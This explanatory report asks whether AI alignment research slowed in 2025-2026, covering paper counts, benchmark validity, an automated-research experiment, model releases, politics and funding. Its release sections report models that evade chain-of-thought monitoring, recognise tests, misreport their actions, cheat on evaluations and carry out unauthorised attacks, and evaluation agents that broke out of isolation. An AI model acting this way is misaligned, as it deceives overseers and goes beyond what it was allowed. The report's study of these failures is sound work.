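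Suppose 100 of 10,000 papers are about safety. A classifier finds 90 of them but also wrongly flags 10% of the other 9,900, which is 990 papers. Its total is 1,080 safety papers, and eleven in twelve are mistakes. If the true number then halves or doubles, the total only falls to 1,040 or rises to 1,160.

| True number of safety papers | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Reported share |
|---|---|---|---|
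| 50 | 45 | 995 | 10.4% |
| 100 | 90 | 990 | 10.8% |
| 200 | 180 | 980 | 11.6% |

If alignment research halved, a drop deep enough to count towards a winter, the publication count would fall by 4%, and if it doubled, the count would rise by 7%.

If the counters know the error rates, they can correct for them. Let *t* be the proportion of real safety papers that the classifier finds, and *f* the proportion of other papers that it wrongly flags. Then

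true share = (reported share − *f*) / (*t* − *f*)

With the figures above, this gives (0.108 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.01, the correct answer. But the correction needs a very accurate value of *f*. If the counters believed *f* was 9% instead of 10%, they would calculate a share of 2.2%, more than double the true 1%. Using a classifier with a tiny *f* from the start is much better.

People sometimes use "10% false positives" to mean that 10% of the flagged papers are not about safety. That kind of error is far less serious. If 128 of the 1,282 papers flagged in 2025 were mistakes, and the proportion was the same in other years, removing them would not change the growth rate.

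The error rate also depends on which papers are tested. Roytburg and Miller tested their keyword search on 225 papers they had labelled by hand and found a false-positive rate of 41.3% for safety. Yet only 11.6% of their full collection matched any safety or ethics term, so the rate among conference papers in general must be much lower. The difference may arise because a third of the test papers were about ethics, which shares many terms with safety. They were right to add a second filter, but the 41.3% rate can't be used to correct a count of the whole collection.

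### A monthly count that could run now

Most AI researchers post their papers on arXiv, a free website, often months before a conference publishes them, so a count of arXiv papers could be current to the previous month. Roytburg and Miller chose not to use arXiv because its papers aren't peer-reviewed and many appear again at conferences. Neither is a serious problem for measuring activity. The count would avoid duplicates by including each arXiv paper once, in the month its first version appeared, and not adding papers from conferences.

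A researcher counting alignment papers would first choose a fixed list of arXiv subject categories, such as artificial intelligence, machine learning, language and computer vision. The denominator would be all the papers in those categories, each counted once. The researcher would also need a written definition of alignment research, with rules for borderline cases, and separate labels for alignment and other safety research. Silva and Oduro's two-stage method would keep the cost down, since using a short prompt first made their classification about 81% cheaper than giving every paper the long prompt.

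The classifier also has to stay the same. Silva and Oduro ran their models at a setting that makes the answers partly random, so a second run would probably label some papers differently. A monthly count should use the least random setting available. Switching to a better model later would mean relabeling all the earlier months, because otherwise an improvement in the model could look like a change in the field.

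Each month, two people would check a random sample of papers by hand, including some that the model rejected, without seeing the model's labels. Suppose the model flags 500 of 10,000 papers. The checkers read 200 of the flagged papers and find that 170 are about safety, which suggests 425 safety papers among the 500. They also read 400 of the 9,500 rejected papers and find 4 about safety, which suggests another 95. The best estimate is then 520 safety papers, or 5.2% of the 10,000.

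Most of the uncertainty comes from those four papers. Finding 4 in 400 is compatible with a true rate of about 0.4% to 2.5%, or roughly 40 to 240 missed papers. Pooling the samples from a whole year would narrow this range considerably, provided the model's error rate is stable.

The results should include both the number of alignment papers and their share of all AI papers. They should also compare each month with the same month a year earlier, because submissions rise around conference deadlines. To check for relabelling, researchers could remove words such as "safety" and "alignment" from a sample of abstracts and classify them again. If the number of papers that count as alignment research only because of those words rises every year, authors are probably changing their descriptions more than their research. Posts on forums and lab websites belong in a separate series, since a lab that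 moved its work from arXiv to its own blog would otherwise appear to have stopped publishing.

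## Have results slowed?

Funding, headcounts and paper counts measure the effort that goes into alignment, but all three can grow while the field's main problems stay unsolved. To judge progress, people have used scores on safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks), the rate at which released models misbehave, experts' estimates of how much is solved, and the gap between what models can do and what anyone can verify about them. None of these is an agreed measure, and they currently support different conclusions.

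The hardest part of alignment concerns systems more capable than the people overseeing them. Jan Leike told Transformer that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman yet. A method that works on every current model could fail on a superhuman one, and today's scores wouldn't let us predict that failure.

"Safety" covers properties that don't rise and fall together. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety, and compared the rankings. Safety benchmarks that claimed to measure the same thing often ranked the models differently. An average of all 39 would therefore depend heavily on the choice of benchmarks.

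### Safety scores that follow capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), a group led by the Center for AI Safety, asked whether safety benchmarks measured anything that general ability did not. They scored 26 chat models on twelve tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most. This combination, which they called the capabilities score, captured about 71% of the variation. They then ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means the same order, 0% no relation and −100% the reverse order.

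| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages (used in scalable oversight research) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people tend to prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
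| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists attempts to trick it into harmful answers | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with model capability. A company could therefore raise its TruthfulQA score by training a larger model and advertise the result as a safety advance, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. The larger model would repeat fewer misconceptions, but the improvement would have come without any alignment research, so it could not show whether that research was progressing.

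How a score is calculated can matter as much as what it measures. Ren and colleagues tested two measures of how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while RMS calibration error had a correlation of only 20.1%.

The models in the study are now old, and a correlation across 26 models is imprecise. If the measured correlation is 30%, the true one could easily be zero, though not if the measured one is above 80%. A low correlation also doesn't make a benchmark good, as Ren and colleagues point out, since a list of random numbers wouldn't correlate with anything.

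Later work mostly supports the warning. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ-accuracy, a test of social bias, ranked models more like reasoning tests than like other bias tests. It is often the only bias benchmark that companies report for new commercial models. But some safety results don't closely follow capability. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how inclined models are towards dangerous actions, found a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and a popular rating of general ability. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compared smaller and larger models from the same families. In 12.5% of cases, the larger gpt-oss model was unsafe and the smaller one was safe. In the Qwen3.6 family, the larger model was worse in 1.2% of cases and better in 16.2%.

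Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, reran four safety benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. One of the four, R-Judge, asks a model to label records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe. Its headline score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct. If a proportion π of the records is unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" scores

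F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

In R-Judge π is 0.527, so this program scores 0.690 without reading anything. Five of the 21 real models scored lower.

Wang and colleagues also found that small samples can produce patterns that disappear in larger ones. Among seven models, those that did better on one benchmark seemed to do worse on another, with a correlation of −0.64. Among 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. A trend based on a few flagship models each year could be false for the same reason.

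### Are newer models better behaved?

*The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures* (2026) compared older and newer models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI on eight undesirable traits, such as sycophancy towards authority. The newer model showed less of the trait in 26 of 30 comparisons. The paper puts the probability of this happening by chance at about 3 in 100,000, but that figure assumes the comparisons are independent. They come from only four pairs of models, and one change in a company's training could improve all eight traits. All four pairs would improve by chance one time in 16. The result is still encouraging, particularly because sycophancy had increased with capability in the older models that Ren and colleagues tested.

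A test that tried to provoke harmful answers had mixed results. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) followed eight releases and found that the success rate of attacks rose by 8% for newer GPT models and 10% for newer Claude models, but fell by 7% for newer Pixtral models and 5% for newer Qwen models. For GPT models, the whole increase came from prompts that included images, while text-only attacks became slightly less successful. Claude remained the safest family and Pixtral the riskiest, so whether a family improved or worsened is a poor guide to how safe it is compared with the others.

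Progress has not been smooth either. Leike recalls in *Alignment is not solved* that early models trained with heavy reinforcement learning cheated on coding tests and often deceived people, though he thinks alignment increasingly looks solvable. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), whose graphs show intuitions rather than data, argues that more capable models have also become more aligned, but not by enough to match the higher stakes.

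A controlled experiment can separate the effect of alignment work from the effect of scale. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) compares two models trained with the same amount of computing power. In one, alignment-focused material replaced 5% of the training data. That model did better on alignment tests, was no harder to monitor, and matched or beat the other on every capability test, scoring 30.5% rather than 23.4% on a coding benchmark. Some of the alignment gain may have come from the model's greater general ability, but none came from extra computing power.

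### An experiment with automated researchers

The clearest recent evidence that some alignment work is speeding up comes from Anthropic. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents to fix ten known failures in small open models. The failures included sycophancy, deception, invented facts, leaks of private information and obedience to instructions hidden in a document.

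Five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, wrote up a method before seeing any results, trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip and sent it to a separate evaluator. It then looked at the other agents' findings and tried again. The rules barred agents from copying the behaviour of a stronger model. The evaluator also rejected any method that significantly damaged general knowledge, mathematics or instruction-following.

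The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

closed fraction = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A model that went from 0.6 to 0.8 on a benchmark with a maximum of 1 would close half the gap. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues combined the fractions closed with a geometric mean, which multiplies them and takes the root. A method that closed half the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero, so agents could not score well by improving on one benchmark alone.

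For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They also reduced bad behaviour in almost every setting of a separate audit, in which an AI system holds simulated conversations designed to provoke such behaviour.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas for seven of the failures, working for up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favored the agents. The researchers had one attempt and never saw a result, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so it could owe a lot to luck. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and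 passed the capability check. On the other four, the agents took an average of 8.6 hours to overtake the best human idea.

Cost may matter more than who won. At the paper's rate of about $4 an hour per agent, five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, plus the cost of the chips for training. One researcher's eight hours cost $1,200. Starting the agents from a human idea instead of letting them choose their own did not help.

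Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 training examples, Sonnet 5 brought the early version's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. The early version had already received some alignment-relevant training before Sonnet 5 began.

These results all concern failures that people had already described and built tests for. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the improvements survive long further training on other tasks. The agents also relied heavily on published ideas. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods used the same basic approach, which builds on earlier human work. The experiment therefore shows that applying known ideas has become fast and cheap, but it provides much less evidence about whether researchers are still finding new ones. Agents cheated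 in 39 of 1,601 cases, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score, and none of those methods became a reported result.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, worry about the work that has no such tests. Much alignment research involves tasks where people struggle to tell a good answer from a bad one, such as judging whether a body of evidence shows that a system is safe. On these tasks, agents could produce convincing work with mistakes that neither they nor their supervisors notice, even if no agent is trying to cause harm. Developers would then believe they had aligned the next system when they hadn't.

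The two papers are compatible. If agents quickly fix problems that have benchmarks, the remaining problems will increasingly be ones without them. Chen and colleagues also expect trouble with measurable failures, because some may appear only in tasks that last for days. Each experiment would then take much longer, so results could slow and alignment could improve more slowly than capability, even if the field lost no money or staff.

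### Better behaved but harder to check

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the model as better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But its reasoning was harder to monitor. Developers look for signs of bad intentions in a model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working through a problem. Astra had more control over this text than Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed Astra to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI found no evidence of reasoning concealed inside unrelated text, and stresses that the worrying results came largely from tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring.

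The second finding weakens the first a little. If some of the flags depended on reading the model's reasoning, a model that reveals less of its reasoning would be flagged less often even if it behaved no better. Outside experts told Fortune (2026) they were more concerned that Astra's design, which lets the model do more of its computation without written text, could become normal across the industry and eventually produce models whose reasoning nobody can read.

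Astra's results also look worse in the UK AI Security Institute's tests than in OpenAI's. The institute ran simulated cybersecurity exercises in which some targets were off limits. Astra carried out a complete unauthorised attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. OpenAI's usual safeguards were off, and Astra may have suspected the exercise wasn't real. Finishing an attack also takes skill, so a more capable model could have a higher rate without being more willing to break rules. Skill doesn't explain everything, though, because in some runs Astra reasoned that an action was out of bounds and went ahead anyway.

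Later that month OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes described its actions inaccurately, and tended to exceed its authority without checking back. It was also better at complex tasks and less likely to give up early, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*. These changes may be connected, since a model that persists through obstacles is more likely to push past one it should respect.

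The shelving can count as evidence on either side, because the model had regressed but OpenAI's tests caught the problem before release. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* quotes an earlier report in which OpenAI said that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

OpenAI unveiled GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months after shelving GPT-6.1, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). In OpenAI's own assessment, which Zvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. It also showed more signs of recognising tests and was better at evading monitoring in some tests. Zvi argues that similar scores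 mean alignment has got worse, because evaluations become more misleading over time. He is probably right in this case, since a model that recognises a test can behave better in it than it would elsewhere.

Across these releases, OpenAI reported one clear improvement in behaviour and then little change, while monitoring became harder both times. Evidence from one company over a few months is too limited to establish a trend for the field, but it shows why counts of observed misbehaviour need to be considered alongside how hard the models are to monitor.

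*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) proposes a way to quantify the gap between capability and alignment. It treats the burden of keeping a model aligned as proportional to capability raised to a power α. If α is below 1, the burden grows more slowly than capability. If α is above 1, it grows faster, and the developer builds up "alignment debt". A tenfold rise in capability would multiply the burden by about 6 if α were 0.8, and by about 16 if α were 1.2.

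In the paper's toy model, observed alignment can stay at 100% while true alignment falls, because developers correct the failures they detect and undetected ones accumulate. The decline follows from parameters chosen for illustration, so the toy model shows how measurements could mislead but is not evidence about real models. According to the paper, measurements on small models can also underestimate α for large ones, because different risks grow at different rates and a fast-growing one may be too rare in a small model to affect the result.

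### How much of the problem is solved?

Some experts have become much more optimistic. According to Transformer, David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment makes no further progress. At least one researcher has left alignment research because he thinks current methods will be enough. Others think the main difficulty is still ahead. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests alignment methods, writes in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that most current language models are pretty well aligned. But he told Transformer that the crucial problem will be overseeing systems smarter than people.

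Estimates of the risk of catastrophe are a poor measure of research progress because they also depend on politics and on how fast companies move. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has written that the risk from misalignment could fall to 7%, but only with international coordination and heavy investment in safety.

In *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026), Roger Dearnaley guesses that the work is 10–20% done. He compares the person-years spent on AI safety, including alignment, with those spent on three other large problems.

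| Project | Person-years | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Making steam engines safe | 15,000–30,000 | About 1700 to 1900 |
| Rocketry up to the end of the Apollo Moon programme | 3.3–3.7 million | 1903 to 1972 |
| P versus NP, an unsolved question in theoretical computer science | 3,000–6,000 so far | The past 55 years |
| AI safety and alignment | 3,600–27,000 so far | 2001 to 2026 |

He then compares how far the other projects had got after a similar amount of work. Steam safety was nearly finished when it reached 10,000 person-years in the 1880s. Rocketry reached that total around 1950, when few people expected a Moon landing soon. Alignment seems to him less finished than steam safety was, but further along than rocketry. He therefore expects it to need more work than steam safety and probably less than Apollo, unless it turns out to be like P versus NP, where progress depends on a new idea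 and extra staff may not help.

Dearnaley supports his percentage by judging which dangers on a well-known 2022 list still apply. He thinks several have gone away because AI took the form of language models, which learn a great deal about human values from text. In the 2000s, researchers had feared they would have to write those values out by hand. Much of this improvement is luck, so the solved share of the problem could have grown since 2022 even if alignment research had stalled.

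The person-year figures are very rough. Dearnaley got them from chatbots, and two of the estimates for AI safety did not overlap. He used the lowest and highest figures to get a range he could defend. Stephen McAleese's headcount offers a partial check. If the technical field grew by 21% a year until it reached 604 people in 2025, its total through 2025 is about 604 × 1.21 / 0.21 ≈ 3,480 person-years, close to the bottom of Dearnaley's range. McAleese certainly missed people, but to reach 27,000 he would have had to miss almost seven for every one he counted.

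The comparison with steam also depends on what counts as work. Boiler inspection accounts for 10,000 to 20,000 person-years, about two-thirds of the steam total. Without it, making steam engines safe took between 2,600 and 9,500 person-years, and alignment may already have used more than that. A person-year in 1850 also may not be equivalent to one in 2026, especially if AI agents now do part of the research.

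Taken literally, the estimate means the whole task could take anywhere from 18,000 person-years (if 3,600 were 20% of it) to 270,000 (if 27,000 were 10%). Dearnaley admits that his judgement rests partly on gut feeling, but he still concludes that the field probably won't finish in time at its current rate of growth. Repeating the estimate every year would not reveal a slowdown in results, because person-years measure effort and increase even if nobody learns anything.

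### What a yearly measure would need

Tests go out of date quickly, so a yearly measure would have to stay comparable when the tests change. Suppose a model from 2026 misbehaves in 40 of 1,000 tasks. A year later the testers write 1,000 harder tasks, and a new model misbehaves in 60 of them. If the old model misbehaves in 80 of the harder tasks, the rate has fallen by 25%, even though the yearly figure rose by 50%. The testers therefore need to run old and new models on the same tasks each year, and companies would have to keep old models available to them.

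The tests should cover a fixed list of failures, with several benchmarks for each, and some tasks should stay secret so nobody can train on them. Testers should record how often a model attempts something forbidden separately from how often it succeeds, because success also reflects skill. They should publish how strongly each score correlates with general capability, as Ren and colleagues recommend. To test whether alignment methods are improving, they could train pairs of models with the same computing power, one using the year's best methods and the other using an older set.

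Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so evidence from outside the tests matters too. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), which introduces an alignment benchmark, suggests comparing scores with incident reports and users' complaints. If scores improve while incidents per million tasks rise, the scores are probably measuring the wrong thing. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes letting outside evaluators examine a model during training, before release and in use, and judge whether current alignment techniques will still work on its successors. They would see problems that the company fixed before anyone else could count them.

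The ability to verify alignment should be measured separately from the rate of misbehaviour. Researchers could plant hidden flaws in models as capable as the newest ones on the market and ask independent auditors to find them. If the auditors found 30 of 50 flaws one year and 20 of 50 the next, verification would be falling behind, regardless of the models' scores. Averaging the two measures would hide both changes if a model like Astra improved on one and got worse on the other.

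Even with a good measure, we would need at least three yearly readings to detect a slowdown, because we would have to compare one year's improvement with the next. A series that began in 2026 could not show a slowdown before 2028.

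## Did politics and public attention turn away?

Writers who warned of a safety winter in 2025 mostly blamed governments. For that explanation to be right, governments must have withdrawn support, this must have affected alignment researchers, and the research must have declined afterwards. Governments became less supportive of AI safety in 2025, at least in what they said and signed. But there is little evidence that alignment researchers lost money or jobs as a result, and private funding for the field very probably grew that year.

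### Words and budgets

In 2023 the G7 countries wrote a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers. According to Kraus, it dealt mostly with risks, and it covered investment in safety research and tests of whether models could copy themselves. The G7's 2025 statement focused more on power grids and on who might miss out on the technology. The Paris summit in February 2025 had already shifted in a similar way. It produced twelve-figure investment pledges, the United States and Britain refused to sign a statement on AI ethics, and US vice president JD Vance criticised "hand-wringing about safety".

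All of this was a change in rhetoric, and G7 statements don't set research budgets. Vance's speech probably mattered more than the communiqués, because American officials could tell from it what their superiors wanted to hear.

The safety institutes are a better test because their staff and budgets can be cut. Soon after the Paris summit, Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute and said that it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Neither subject is central to alignment, so dropping them could have freed staff for alignment work. The £100 million that the government announced in 2023 for the institute's predecessor, a taskforce, was launch funding rather than a yearly budget, so it is a poor baseline for later years. But a few months after the name change, the institute launched the Alignment Project, its fund for outside alignment research, which is hard to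 reconcile with a retreat from the subject.

The American institute changed more. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and gained the task of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". Kraus reports no cut in its budget or staff, but a new task can reduce research even when both stay the same. For example, if an institute has 50 people testing models and moves ten of them to studying foreign laws, it loses a fifth of its testing capacity.

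The word "safety" had also become a liability in Washington. Some Republicans took it as a euphemism for left-wing social policy, and Senator Ted Cruz accused one AI policy nonprofit of promoting "so-called 'safety' standards" linked to censorship. An official who wanted to protect technical work on dangerous models might therefore have wanted to rename it. This is a guess about motives, but it is another reason not to assume that renaming the work meant cutting it.

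Kraus also doubts that Donald Trump's return to office explains everything. France joined Germany and Italy in opposing EU rules on general-purpose AI in late 2023, about a year before the American election. It had a promising AI company, Mistral, to protect. Some cooperation survived in 2025. Several of the institutes kept testing models together, and a government-backed effort in Singapore produced a list of research priorities for AI safety. Kraus considers these exceptions, and he seems right about diplomacy.

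### How much research depends on governments?

Cuts to science agencies threaten research more directly than renaming an institute does. In the United States, the president proposes a budget, but Congress decides what each agency receives. A proposed cut of 50% is therefore not evidence that anyone has lost half their funding, though it can still do damage if universities hire fewer people while they wait for a decision.

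Stephen McAleese found $111.2 million in AI safety funding for 2024, of which the philanthropic funders in the earlier tables gave $82.3 million. The other $28.9 million came from all remaining funders, including the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and OpenAI's one-off grants. If the NSF had stopped funding AI safety altogether, the direct loss would have been at most 26% of the total by this count, and probably much less. That would be painful for the university groups that lost grants, but it couldn't halve the field's funding by itself.

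The ceiling is too low in one respect, because a list of safety grants omits what universities spend on professors' pay, doctoral training and computers. A general cut to American science funding could shrink these budgets and weaken alignment research even if every grant with "safety" in its title survived.

Governments can also affect research through law, since a company that must test its models before release has to hire people to do it. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew its AI liability directive, and the US Congress considered banning most state AI laws. Measures like these could lower the demand for safety staff, though much of the work affected would be compliance rather than alignment research.

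### Three ways to measure attention

Public attention is hard to measure. Google Trends, the usual source of search data, shows searches for a phrase as a share of all searches, scaled so that the highest share on the chart equals 100. Kraus uses it to show that American searches for "AI race" rose significantly after ChatGPT came out. The scaling can hide a decline. If searches for "AI safety" ran at 20 per million in 2024, fell to 15 in 2025 and jumped to 300 after some alarming event in 2026, the chart would show 7, 5 and 100, and the fall of a quarter in 2025 would be hard to see. Choosing the phrase is also difficult, because many people who search for "alignment" are looking for information about car wheels.

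Counts of press articles have the same problem with phrases, and they also include copies. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* came from a syndicated feed, and UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* retells a TechCrunch article. In a simple count, each copy would add to the apparent attention. The count would also rise if newspapers published more articles on every subject, so it needs to be divided by the total number of articles.

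Polls measure public concern directly, but the results depend on the questions. Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*, a Greek report on a survey of American fears, reported that AI had entered the top ten for the first time. Researchers at Chapman University had found two AI fears in third and seventh place in April 2026. But that was the first year they had asked about AI specifically, so the survey can't show whether the fear was new.

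Two articles about an NBC exit poll from the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026 describe its subject differently. *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports that 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor. Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* gives the sum, 56%, as the share moved by "AI and data centers". If the question was only about data centres, the second article presents worries about power bills and noisy buildings as worries about AI.

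### Concern stayed level while governments cooled

The best time series on concern about AI comes from Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026). Pew has asked American adults every year since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited.

| Year | More concerned than excited | Republicans | Democrats |
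|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 31% |
| 2022 | 38% | 45% | 31% |
| 2023 | 52% | 59% | 46% |
| 2024 | 51% | 55% | 46% |
| 2025 | 50% | 50% | 51% |
| 2026 | 52% | 49% | 56% |

Public concern jumped in 2023, after ChatGPT's release, and has barely moved since. If each reading has a margin of error of about two points, the two-point rise from 2025 to 2026 is not statistically significant by the Census Bureau's test (2 / √8 ≈ 0.7, below the threshold of 1). Public concern therefore held steady during the months when governments stopped talking about safety.

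Although the total held steady, concern fell by ten points among Republicans and rose by ten among Democrats from 2023 to 2026. The largest changes were among conservative Republicans and liberal Democrats. Republican politicians who played down AI risk in 2025 were at least moving in the same direction as their voters.

Pew conducted the 2026 survey from 22 to 28 June, before the events that brought politicians back to the subject. Much of the concern is not about alignment. In the same survey, 71% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024 (Pew Research Center, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, 2026). Worry about job losses gives people no particular reason to want alignment research, because even a perfectly obedient AI system could replace workers.

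People can also worry about an issue without voting on it. GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* reported in March 2026 that a US analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group expected AI to be "background music" in the campaign. By October it mattered somewhat more than that. *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) reports that 44% of voters called AI very important to their vote, which placed it 11th of 16 issues. Around the same time, the Democratic pollster David Shor put it 22nd of 39, about level with crime.

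These two ranks can't show a trend because they come from different lists, and an issue can rank lower on a longer list just because there are more issues to rank. Shor did compare his own results over time, and said that AI's importance to voters had risen as much in one week as in the whole previous year. Zvi, who relays this, still describes its importance as low. Americans' concern held up during the retreat, but it is unclear whether AI slipped down their list of priorities, because no comparable ranking runs from 2023 to 2026.

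### The return of attention in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were supposed to be isolated from outside systems.

Over the following months, the Hugging Face intrusion became a standard example in Congress. A Senate subcommittee held a hearing on "rogue AI" with witnesses from the testing organisations METR and Apollo Research. According to an enthusiastic viewer's account that Zvi reprints, one senator asked whether to outlaw recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI about the intrusion, and a legal advocacy group sued the company. Nate Soares, who has warned about superhuman AI for years, went to Washington to meet one member of Congress, but about six came through the room with questions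 such as "How much time do we have?"

The intrusion was probably not the only cause. Zvi places the tipping point at the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher whose warning spread widely online in September, about two months after the intrusion. Resignations and investigations kept attention on the story, and their effects would be hard to separate from those of the intrusion.

The White House also responded. Its new Super Intelligence Force first met in October, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). The force commissioned an evaluation of AI risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, and assigned one official to set up an incident-reporting system. Control of models is close to alignment, and this response was a large change for an administration whose vice president had mocked worries about safety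 20 months earlier.

But hearings, subpoenas and a commissioned report are not research funding, and neither was the G7 statement. If the political statements of 2025 don't count as a cut in research, those of 2026 don't count as an increase. Better incident reports could show alignment researchers how deployed systems fail, but research on those failures would still need funding.

### What safety groups bought in the elections

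The return brought a lot of money into politics. Public First, a group that favours stricter rules and is backed by Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, spent more than $63 million on the midterms by its own count. Open Philanthropy gave almost exactly the same amount to AI safety in 2024. The main group on the other side, Leading the Future, spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit. Its backers include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. After OpenAI staff protested, Brockman dropped a plan to give a further $25 million.

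| Group | Spent | Candidates elected | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First | over $63m | 10 of 17 | 59% |
| Leading the Future | at least $54m | 41 of 48 | 85% |

The success rates are almost useless for comparing the two, because Leading the Future spread its money more widely and backed many candidates in safe seats. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows how much this can matter, using the example of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency group that claimed a success rate of about 92%. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were the clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races (56%).

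The safety side lost the most expensive direct contest between the two AI groups. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, lost a Democratic primary in June after Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat him and Public First spent $15 million to help him. The industry gained little from his defeat, because the winner, Micah Lasher, has since called for "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Public First also backed Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, the architects of two other state AI laws, who will both enter the House. Several Republicans it supported lost, as UA.News notes.

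AI safety was not the main reason for these results. Anger over data centres helped Democrats win control of Congress, according to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026). The swing brought them victories even in Texas and South Carolina. *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, reports that both AI groups had largely stopped directly supporting candidates by the general election. By one tally, voters also sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballots. These measures dealt with construction bans, energy limits and planning approval, none of which requires a company to understand its models' goals.

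The new Congress may be friendlier to AI safety, but a law would still be hard to pass because a minority can block most bills in the Senate and the president can veto them. Funding in a science budget might help alignment research more than a law on AI would. It draws much less attention and could be easier to get.

### Setting the dates side by side

If political support drove alignment research, funding and the number of papers should have grown while governments were interested and weakened after they lost interest. Funding figures for AI safety as a whole show nearly the opposite.

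| Period | Governments | Money for AI safety | Safety papers at ten conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 and 2024 | Safety summits in Britain and Seoul, first safety institutes | Four large donors gave 31% less than in 2022 | 160, then 580 |
| 2025 | Paris summit, renamed institutes, G7 statement without "safety" | About $566m, very probably more than in 2024 | 1,282 |
| 2026 | Interest returns from the summer | About $1.85bn planned | No full count yet |

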